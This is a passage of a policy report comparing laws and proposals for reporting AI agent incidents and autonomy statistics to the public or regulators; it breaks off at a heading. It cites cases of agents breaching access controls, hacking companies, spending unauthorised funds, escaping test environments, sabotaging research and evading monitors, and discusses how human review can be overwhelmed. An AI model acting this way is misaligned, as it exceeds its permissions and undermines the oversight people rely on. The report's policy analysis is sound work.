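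OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta explain that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report anything. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion into a company's servers arguably causes none of these. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, also names cyberattacks and asks for a first report within five days.

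California's definition is even harder to meet. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the thresholds for catastrophic risk are high. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. After the Hugging Face attack, a lawyer for the developer could have disputed each of these points. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

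Companies therefore largely decide when to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident, a month's delay would have been about twice as long as California allows and ten times as long as New York and Illinois will allow.

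A broader definition of an incident is the obvious remedy, and California's agency recommends expanding incident reporting, but it is hard to decide how broad the definition should be. The rate Anthropic reported implies that its safeguards blocked more than 21,000 agent actions in its August data alone. A state office could not usefully read that many separate reports. A monthly count, reported with the total number of decisions, would be far more manageable, but no incident law requires this kind of statistic.

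To judge how unusual a serious incident like the Hugging Face attack was, a regulator would need to know how many agents OpenAI was running in comparable tests, and for how long. The AI Office can press OpenAI for details of this case, but the incident rules don't give it regular data to compare them with.

### Bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Members of Congress have introduced many bills since the summer, most of which would regulate agent security or model releases.

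Organisations often do not know which agents are running on their own networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026 to address this problem. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Organisations that followed the standards would keep a continuous inventory of their agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

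With an inventory and reliable logs, an organisation could calculate almost any autonomy statistic for its own agents. But the bill's sponsors describe no duty to report these figures, and the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would face more pressure to adopt them. This pressure might be the bill's main contribution to autonomy reporting, because a government that bought agents on these terms could ask its suppliers for comparable records.

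Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a consumer bill, would let users appoint an agent to shop or manage accounts and require large platforms to admit it on the same terms as the user. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner's draft included a federal registry of trusted agents. The bill introduced in July would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), certify that they meet privacy and security duties, and maintain auditable records in real time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill is now before the Senate Commerce Committee.

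From registration, the FTC would learn which companies supply these agents, but not how many purchases a given agent had made or how many of them a person had approved. Davis Wright Tremaine describes only one kind of event that the FTC would hear about, which is a platform denying an agent access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the registry, because OpenAI was testing them and no consumer had appointed them. Warner's Secure AI Development Act, part of the same package, addresses that kind of case with mandatory testing before deployment and a system for reporting incidents, but the reporting would be voluntary.

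Three broader proposals deal with frontier AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Pistillo and colleagues write that it would require frontier AI frameworks like those in California, among other things. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer (December 2026), reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

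None of these main provisions requires companies to report regular figures on agent use. The SAFE AI Act could still give officials the best view of that use, since an evaluator working inside a company could ask to see its logs and count whatever seemed important. But the evaluator's findings about one company would not by themselves give the public, or even other officials, figures to track over time.

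Pistillo and colleagues reviewed laws and proposals including SB 53, the EU Code of Practice, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. They found that these "largely stop short" of requiring specific information about how far companies have handed AI research to agents. Two bills in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the Workforce Transparency Act, call for regular figures on employment instead.

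None of the federal bills is close to becoming law, and California may well act first. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Reporting duties compared

The table shows each law or proposal as it stood in early December 2026. The last column covers only required figures, and automation levels count as figures.

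| Law or proposal | What companies report | To whom | Autonomy statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The public | No |
| | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | No, though the internal-use summaries could carry them |
| California agency's recommendation | Automation levels in AI research and development | For legislators to decide | Yes, for AI companies' own research only |
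| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety documents; incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours | The state | None in the incident duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents; logs on request | National authorities | No, though logs could supply them |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Serious incidents; model reports from companies that sign the Code | AI Office | No, only a description of use |
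| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | No reporting duty described; inventories and logs stay with the organisation | No one outside | No |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Registration and certification of agent providers | Federal Trade Commission | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier AI frameworks | The public | None among its main provisions |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Information needed for approval before release | Commerce Department regulator | None among its main provisions |
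| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Access for government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department regulator | None among its main provisions, though evaluators might compile them |

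## The case for mandatory public statistics

The demand for mandatory public statistics began with chatbots. While the EU AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay on the subject for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It listed facts that nobody outside the companies knew, such as how many people asked chatbots for medical advice and how often the answers were wrong. "The debate about the harms of AI is happening in a data vacuum," they wrote. They wanted AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defined and detected it, report how often it occurred, and assess how well its safeguards worked.

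Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about text and images, but much of their reasoning also applies to agents. Laboratory tests cannot show how people use a system after its release. Publishing a frequency also takes much less work than checking every interaction, because a small sample is enough to estimate it. With 10,000 randomly chosen turns, for example, a company could estimate a 9% interruption rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling works badly for rare events, though. Anthropic's safeguards block one in 47,000 agent decisions, so a sample of 10,000 would probably include no blocked decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist over cost, reputation and competition, and concluded that if companies did not become more transparent, "policymakers must require them to."

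In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) extended the idea from harmful content to ordinary use. They listed figures that governments could request, including the volume of model use in total and by industry, and how far applications use tools, which they saw as a guide to AI's "potential to operate autonomously". They considered both voluntary and compulsory collection. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but they depend on goodwill and may draw data mainly from the companies most willing to share it.

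More recent work applies the concern to agents. Kolt (2025) argued that developers and regulators should prioritize visibility into agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, wrote that governments "lack an understanding of how AI agents are currently being used". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls for "ongoing visibility into how these systems behave in practice". The case for mandatory public statistics combines this concern with Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for compulsory publication.

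### Incident counts without exposure

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June.

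*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a count of reported incidents is a poor measure of risk. The count depends on how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report an incident. OpenAI's agents may have behaved unusually badly in May and June, but OpenAI may also have run more of them then, or examined those months more closely afterwards. Its ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI gives no total and the ratio covers agents that help researchers, while the published cases include models in testing.

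Suppose two companies report their incidents along with their agent-hours (one agent working for one hour is one agent-hour).

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 19 | 5 |
| Agent-hours | 50 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 0.38 | 2.5 |

Company A had almost four times as many incidents as Company B, but a lower incident rate. At B's rate, A would have had 125 incidents. Chance could explain some of the gap, since B had only five incidents. But if incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.2 to 0.6 per million for A and 0.8 to 5.8 for B, so A still looks safer.

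That conclusion assumes that both companies detect their incidents equally well. If B catches every incident and A catches one in ten, A actually had 190 incidents, or 3.8 per million, and B has the better record. Stein and colleagues warn that compulsory misuse statistics could give companies a reason to detect less misuse, and the same could happen with agent incidents. A report that gave exposure but not the share of activity monitored could reward the company that monitored the least.

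The same problem affects much larger counts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. But the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 5% if they came from 400,000 runs and 0.05% if they came from 40 million. Anthropic does publish some rates, such as the 1.5% of runs in which its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment. However, the model could not complete the task in those experiments without escaping, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work.

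California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and its records also show how many miles the cars drove autonomously, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile. They had no such record for deepfake fraud. Instead, they estimated use from the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of old stars every two years. Outside researchers who want to measure agent risk have to rely on similar substitutes.

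*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and finds use rising substantially faster, which would suggest that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. That may not be true of agents, because the usage index mostly reflects consumer products, and the comparison has only three annual data points. The incident index is the weaker of the two, according to the study, because it mixes near misses with actual harm. Publishing agent-hours would improve the measure of use but not the measure of incidents.

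### Trends that outsiders cannot see

Stein's 2026 study also shows how much outsiders can learn without company data. He examined 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers offering payment tools rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

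These are useful early warnings for a security agency or financial regulator. But a download does not show whether an agent ever used the tool, and Stein could not see companies' private tools. The method also cannot show what an agent does with a general-purpose tool such as a web browser, and these tools made up half of downloads by the end of the period. Stein also points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how it is configured, not on which tools it has. Download counts don't show whether a payment tool waits for a person's approval every time or never, but the company running the agent can tell.

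Consumer agencies have the same difficulty with purchases. Tech Policy Press' *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs after its user had asked only where to find the cheapest ones nearby. The story shows an agent can skip a necessary approval, but a consumer agency would also want to know how often this happens and whether it is becoming more common.

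Labour economists have made the most direct request for company data. In Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, the economist Anders Humlum suggests that the government could require AI companies "to disclose usage rates by industries and firm characteristics". Large surveys are expensive for academics, he says, while AI companies already collect this information. In one example of how economists might use such data, Stanford researchers identified the occupations that used AI most from Anthropic's published usage data, combined it with payroll records, and found a 16% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations.

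Humlum's own study of 25,000 Danish workers found no effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Autonomy statistics could help explain such results, because a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot questions and one who hands an agent the monthly accounts both count as AI users. Such data wouldn't necessarily settle this disagreement, which also involves different countries and methods. If accounting firms' agents began working for longer with fewer corrections, economists could look for effects on hiring before those effects were obvious in employment figures.

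### Figures that companies can change or withdraw

Anthropic released the usage data in the Stanford study voluntarily, and it could stop. Companies can also keep publishing but obscure trends by changing their methods, as Anthropic did with its Economic Index in June.

OpenAI has had to write its own rules for reporting misbehaviour. After outsiders exposed an incident involving a wiki, the company said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It then developed a framework and published six cases under it in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides which incidents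 to report under it.

Voluntary reporting can also make the most open company look like the most dangerous. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only show that Anthropic published more, but a reader could conclude that its agents misbehaved seven times as often. METR cautions that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught. If every company had to report on the same terms, none could make itself look safer by staying silent.

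### Bills on AI and jobs

Members of Congress have used similar reasoning in three bills about employment. The bills differ on whether companies should report AI's effects themselves or answer government surveys.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make reporting compulsory. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish summaries and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. It would also decide which private companies to cover, with procedures to keep their proprietary information confidential. A House version followed in June 2026.

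This is close to the reporting system that advocates want for agents, but it requires employers to make a harder judgment about whether AI was a substantial reason for a layoff. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Humlum would treat the answers as an early warning rather than the only measure of job losses. Agent-hours and tool calls come from logs, so a company can count them without judging causes. Reporting incidents and interventions still requires judgment, though less than deciding what caused a layoff.

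The other two bills rely on surveys. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* would add quarterly questions about AI to a Census Bureau survey of businesses for ten years, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026). It would also strengthen the legal basis for several existing labour surveys and require an annual report on AI and the workforce.

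The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (AWARE Act, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics 18 months to start collecting statistics on AI use at work. According to the bill's findings, the bureau's programmes were not designed to provide adequate and timely measures of AI adoption or changes in workers' tasks. A House committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 14 in June, largely along party lines, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*.

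Unlike reports from individual AI companies, surveys can cover a business's use of AI from any developer. A manager can say whether the business uses agents and whether it has stopped hiring bookkeepers. But few managers could accurately estimate how long the agents run or how often staff interrupt them. Surveys would therefore work best alongside statistics from AI companies.

### A minimum public report

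If these arguments hold, a useful report could be short. Each figure would need a common definition, and the company would have to publish it on a fixed timetable.

| Figure | What the company would state with it | Decisions it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours and tool calls, with internal and customer use shown separately | Whether time spent waiting counts | How much testing or inspection to require |
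| Incidents by severity | Definitions, detection methods and the share of activity monitored | Which companies to investigate; whether to tighten incident rules |
| Median, 99th and 99.9th percentile run length | What ends a turn | Whether rules can rely on people watching agents work |
| Interventions per turn, with approvals counted separately | Which user responses count | Which actions should require approval |
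| Tool calls by industry and type of action, including payments | How the company classified them | Financial supervision, consumer protection and job training |

Quarterly reports would suit the speed of change, since the rise in Claude Code's longest turns took little more than three months. When a company changed its method, it could publish one quarter's figures under both the old and new methods, so that readers could see how much of any change in the figures came from the new method.

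Listed companies already have a public channel for some of this information. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* proposes adding AI incidents to the notices that American companies file after important events, and AI risks to their annual reports. A table of exposure figures could accompany those disclosures, although investors and safety regulators may want different breakdowns.

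### What regulators would do with the figures

No regulator has said how it would use such a report. Companies could fairly object to paying for statistics that nobody plans to read. Sceptics add that measures such as run length may mislead even careful readers.

Stein and colleagues reply that governments have to learn which figures are useful by requesting some, analysing them and then asking better questions. This argument supports a trial better than a permanent legal duty, since a government could experiment with voluntary data first. A better answer is that other people can use public statistics even if the regulator has no plan for them. The Stanford researchers found a use for Anthropic's data without waiting for the Department of Labor, and insurers or journalists could likewise find uses for incident rates.

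*Regulating AI Agents* warns that companies can meet many of the EU AI Act's documentation duties with periodic reports that may not help regulators monitor agents. It argues that regulators also need the staff and technical systems to monitor them. A quarterly table would show that intervention rates had halved, but not whether the agents had improved or people had stopped paying attention. Someone would have to examine the underlying activity to find out.

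The clearest example of a possible official user is a central bank. The Bank of England worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the tool monitoring in Stein's study. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or periods, and whether they tend to act at the same time. A central bank could use these figures to look for the risk that many agents withdraw money at once. This is a stronger argument for reporting action volume by type than for reporting run length. Stein leaves open what concentration of agent transfers would make a cascade of failures likely, so the Bank could see the share rise without yet knowing when to act.

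## The case for confidential reporting to government

Some people who support mandatory disclosure want companies to report confidentially to government rather than publish the results. They care most about how AI companies use agents to develop new models, because a fault in the agents' work could carry over into every model the agents help build. Officials could use the figures to see how far a company has automated its research, but publishing them would also show competitors how the company spends its resources and where it is ahead.

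In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and rate how sensitive each one is. They rate data on how a company divides its computing power among its activities as highly sensitive, because it reveals both the company's resources and how productive its research is. They rate staff estimates of how much time AI saves as low in sensitivity, and note that a company with impressive estimates may publish them to attract recruits. If companies choose what to release, outsiders will probably see more staff surveys than computing budgets.

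Companies sometimes publish sensitive figures. Anthropic's September report included a breakdown of its computing power, but for only one week. Supporters of confidential reporting want every leading company to report comparable figures regularly, including unflattering ones, and they accept that the public would not see them.

Three recent proposals show how confidential reporting to government could work. All three deal with AI companies' internal research, so none would cover, for example, an agent that a bank runs to repair its payments software.

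### ARI's adaptation of company filings

ARI's August 2026 blueprint contains the most complete scheme. Rocco writes in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* that the blueprint followed cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

ARI modeled the blueprint's timetable on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. As Tech Policy Press explains, listed companies file quarterly reports and notices of important events. Under ARI's plan, AI developers would file a quarterly report on the automation of their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI expects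 this to cover only a handful of companies.

ARI wants such filings for only one area of risk, AI research. It argues that automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, such as cyberattacks, until new capabilities arrived faster than the government updates its safety standards. It also expects human oversight to weaken as agents take on more work, which would make reporting harder to set up later. The filings could also help settle whether AI that builds better AI will cause runaway progress or stall, a question on which experts disagree.

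The reports would rely on measures that an auditor can check. Companies would report the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research, and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. They could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that agents did, but only as a supplement.

Suppose that autonomous agents use 40% of a company's research computing in one quarter, and that staff examine 1,000 of the agents' 200,000 outputs, or 0.5%. In the next quarter, the agents use 60% of the computing and produce 600,000 outputs, but staff again examine 1,000, so the review rate falls to 0.17%. An official who had the computing share and the review rate for both quarters could see that review had not kept up with automation, but could not tell whether the reviewers understood what they read.

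ARI therefore adds a test of meaningful oversight. Its criteria include whether people can and do step in before an agent's output enters the wider research process, whether they have enough information to verify that the system is safe, and whether they can still assess each distinct action given the volume and speed of the work. Anthropic might already struggle to meet the last of these because of volume, since its staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week out of tens of millions. Its engineers may also check agents' work in other ways, and the regulator would have to decide how much of that counts.

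A lot would depend on rules that nobody has written yet, such as the definition of a material change. The company in the example would have had to file early if the threshold were a rise of 10 percentage points in the agents' share of computing, but it could have waited for its quarterly report if the threshold were 25 points.

The government would keep the filings confidential and use Freedom of Information Act exemptions to protect trade secrets. Companies would publish summaries for only one of the four disclosure categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers this category less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The regulator would also publish an annual report combining the companies' data. In the example, the public might learn that the review rate had fallen to 0.17%, but not that agents were using 60% of the company's research computing.

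ARI keeps the SEC's deadlines but changes the audience, which is a big departure from a system that exists to inform investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) also build on SEC rules in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, but they want the information to remain public.

Confidentiality may not make a company's reports more honest, because the government that receives them can restrict the company. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. ARI proposes penalising knowingly false statements, protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and ensuring that no company is penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. But a truthful filing could still lead the regulator to demand more reports or tighten safety standards, so companies would have some reason to understate their figures.

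ARI returned to the subject in October with a framework. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), the framework aims to give federal officials a better view of whether, and how extensively, developers use their own AI to build new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the framework came out while a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The framework does not appear to change ARI's basic approach, since federal officials are still the intended audience.

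### Four metrics for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest four of their metrics as promising candidates.

The simplest measure is the capital share of research spending, which is the cost of computing divided by all spending on AI research and development, including salaries. A company that spends $6 billion of its $8 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 75%. If agents replaced some of its researchers, the share would rise, but it would also rise if computing became more expensive. If the price doubled and nothing else changed, the company would spend $12 billion out of $14 billion on computing, for a capital share of 86%.

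A breakdown of computing power could help explain such a rise. It would show how much goes to training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and running agents inside the company. If internal use of agents grows much faster than customer use, automation is a more likely explanation than growth in the business. Companies already track their computing closely, but two companies might classify the same job differently.

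Chan and colleagues would survey staff to learn who makes the important decisions, which neither of these figures shows. Whenever a company made a major choice, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model, staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They could also report what oversight people exercised. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because the answers would reveal a company's strategy.

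The remaining metric counts incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor into code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record what the system attempted, how the company detected it, how severe it was, and whether it looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. Agents may try to evade detection, so the true number could be much higher than the count. Publishing the details could damage confidence in the company's products and reveal weaknesses for others to exploit.

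A government could publish industry-wide aggregates without exposing individual companies, but these could hide the most worrying results. Suppose five companies report the share of their major decisions in which people adopted an AI recommendation largely unchanged. One reports 90% and the other four report 15% each. Officials with all five reports would see that one company had handed over most of its major decisions, but the public would see only the 30% average.

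### Apollo's measures of review and decision-making

By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research thought that measures of how much work agents do were becoming less useful. Some, such as the share of code that AI writes, are close to their maximum. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays has no maximum, but Pistillo and colleagues expect the scale of agent use to inflate such ratios until they no longer show how much control people have given up. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents worked throughout, they completed 110,000 agent-workdays in less than four days. That figure doesn't show who chose the problem or checked the agents' work.

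Pistillo and colleagues want a task force at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal standards body, to write a reporting standard quickly. The standard would focus on the extent to which companies let agents review other agents' work and make decisions about research.

One of their measures is review delay, which they call time-to-review-and-patch. It runs from an agent's action until staff have dealt with any problem it caused, including the time before monitoring software flags the action and the time before a person looks at the flag. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. If OpenAI had reported only how quickly its staff responded to the flag, the figure would have been three minutes.

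A government could also treat a growing delay as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 reviews a week, staff would need 100 weeks to review them. A company could probably speed up in an emergency, but agents might do a lot of damage in the meantime. The company could also shorten the reported delay by letting other agents resolve flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those flags separately.

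Review delay covers only the problems that monitoring software notices. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want companies to plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. If the software catches 160 of 200 planted flaws and people find 10 of the other 40, the miss rate is 15%. The U.S. Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners similarly, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. The results probably make a company look better than it is, because reviewers may try harder when they suspect a test. Companies have begun to test their monitoring software this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

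Pistillo and colleagues would measure decision-making by the level of automation in each category of task, and would have companies flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. For example, a company would have to flag a project to make training cheaper if agents chose the next question, designed and ran the experiment, and analysed the results, while a person only supervised and approved their work.

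Automation levels are more informative when reported alongside what agents are permitted to use. An agent that chooses its own research questions but needs approval for every experiment can do less harm than one that can freely use a large share of the company's computing power. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion, and what access agents have to training runs and evaluations.

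Other measures cover decisions where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, test how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals, and describe any case where an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The tests matter because approval can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

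### The three proposals compared

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Developers above the computing and spending thresholds | Autonomous work's share of computing, the share of outputs people examine and the state of human oversight, every quarter and after material changes | Federal regulator | Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight; an annual aggregate report |
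| Chan and colleagues | Frontier AI companies | Capital share, division of computing, AI's role in major decisions and subversion incidents | Governments | Possibly industry-wide aggregates |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Frontier AI companies | Review delay, missed flaws, automation levels by task category, agents' permissions and decisions reserved for people | Government authorities, the public or both | Anything companies put in their public safety reports |

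Only ARI's plan combines a legal duty, a fixed timetable and confidential filings. Chan and colleagues mainly want companies to start tracking their metrics and governments to support them. Pistillo and colleagues are open to public reporting but doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, partly because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence METR saw. Their measures could fit into ARI's filings, since ARI leaves the detailed measurement rules to the regulator.

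### Secret figures and public debate

Confidential filings would not help researchers like the Stanford team that used Anthropic's published data, or voters trying to judge a bill. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for the government, but generally recommends publication, partly so that scientists outside the companies can do better work on AI safety.

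Recent events in Washington have made secrecy look worse. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information about the framework. A similar request for a company's filings under ARI's plan would probably fail, because the plan relies on exemptions from disclosure.

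Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has itself criticised the White House's secrecy, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. It compares AI regulation with banking, where outside auditors understand how regulators define violations and customers know that banks must meet strong standards. The comparison suggests a defence of confidential filings, since people can read the rules that banks must follow without seeing everything that examiners find inside a particular bank. ARI's blueprint would likewise make safety standards and companies' safety frameworks public, while keeping most figures on research automation confidential.

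However, public rules would not fully make up for missing data. A citizen could know what the standard was but not how close a company had come to breaching it. ARI's summaries and annual report would help, but AI use can change a lot within a year. For example, OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays rose by more than 80% between mid-August and mid-November 2026.

Confidential figures are also useful only if officials can understand and act on them. If a regulator overlooks a warning in a public report, a journalist or researcher may still notice it, but if the warning is in a confidential filing, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever know. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials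 directly. The center appears to be the body, since renamed, that Pistillo and colleagues want to write the reporting standard.

Supporters can reply that public statistics need a capable regulator too, since the public cannot stop a dangerous training run. Under ARI's plan, a worrying filing could lead to an examination inside the company. In an extreme case, officials could order the company to halt development immediately, although the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. To use these powers in time, officials need detailed, current information that companies are unlikely to publish.

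This reply is convincing only if someone can check that the regulator is doing its job. ARI would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review the scheme before it expires after nine years. Research practices change within months, so that is far too long to wait. The regulator could also publish how many material-change filings it received each quarter, how many led to an examination and how quickly those examinations began. These figures would reveal little about any one company, but they would show whether officials were acting on the filings.

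## The case for voluntary reporting

A law that requires reporting, whether to the public or to a regulator, must define what to count. Supporters of voluntary reporting think it is too early to write that definition. Companies have only just begun to measure how agents work in practice, so a law passed now might require the wrong metrics for years. Supporters also expect companies to share more when the law protects them than when it compels them. Most people who make these arguments are discussing safety tests or jobs data, and several support mandatory rules on other matters.

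### Metrics that go out of date

Agents have already changed enough to make a definition written in 2025 ambiguous. Anthropic noted in its February study that many of the most sophisticated agents of the previous year worked in a single conversational thread. By early 2026, some systems combined several agents and ran for hours. Suppose a 2025 law had defined run length as the time an agent works on a user's request. If a lead agent and 20 subagents now worked at the same time for 10 minutes, the company could report either 10 minutes or, by adding up every agent's time, 210.

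This is a good reason to keep definitions out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to require reporting at all. Congress could require reports and let a regulator revise the metrics, much as ARI proposes for confidential filings.

Mandatory reporting can also change the behaviour being reported. If companies had to publish the number of human approvals per 100 tool calls, a company could improve its figure by making its agent ask permission more often. Users might then approve requests without reading them.

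Anthropic has a related worry about rules for supervising agents. "It's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns," the company wrote in the February study. It expects requirements such as human approval of every action to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. This objection does not apply to reporting, and in the same part of the study Anthropic urges developers to invest in monitoring agents after release. It also notes that it has its own data because it chose to build the systems to collect them. Supporters of voluntary reporting can take that as evidence that companies will do the work unprompted, but a company that chooses not to build such systems will have no data to report.

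The argument about protection has a precedent in airlines' voluntary flight-data programmes. Its most developed version for AI is the bill from Senators Warner and Budd.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

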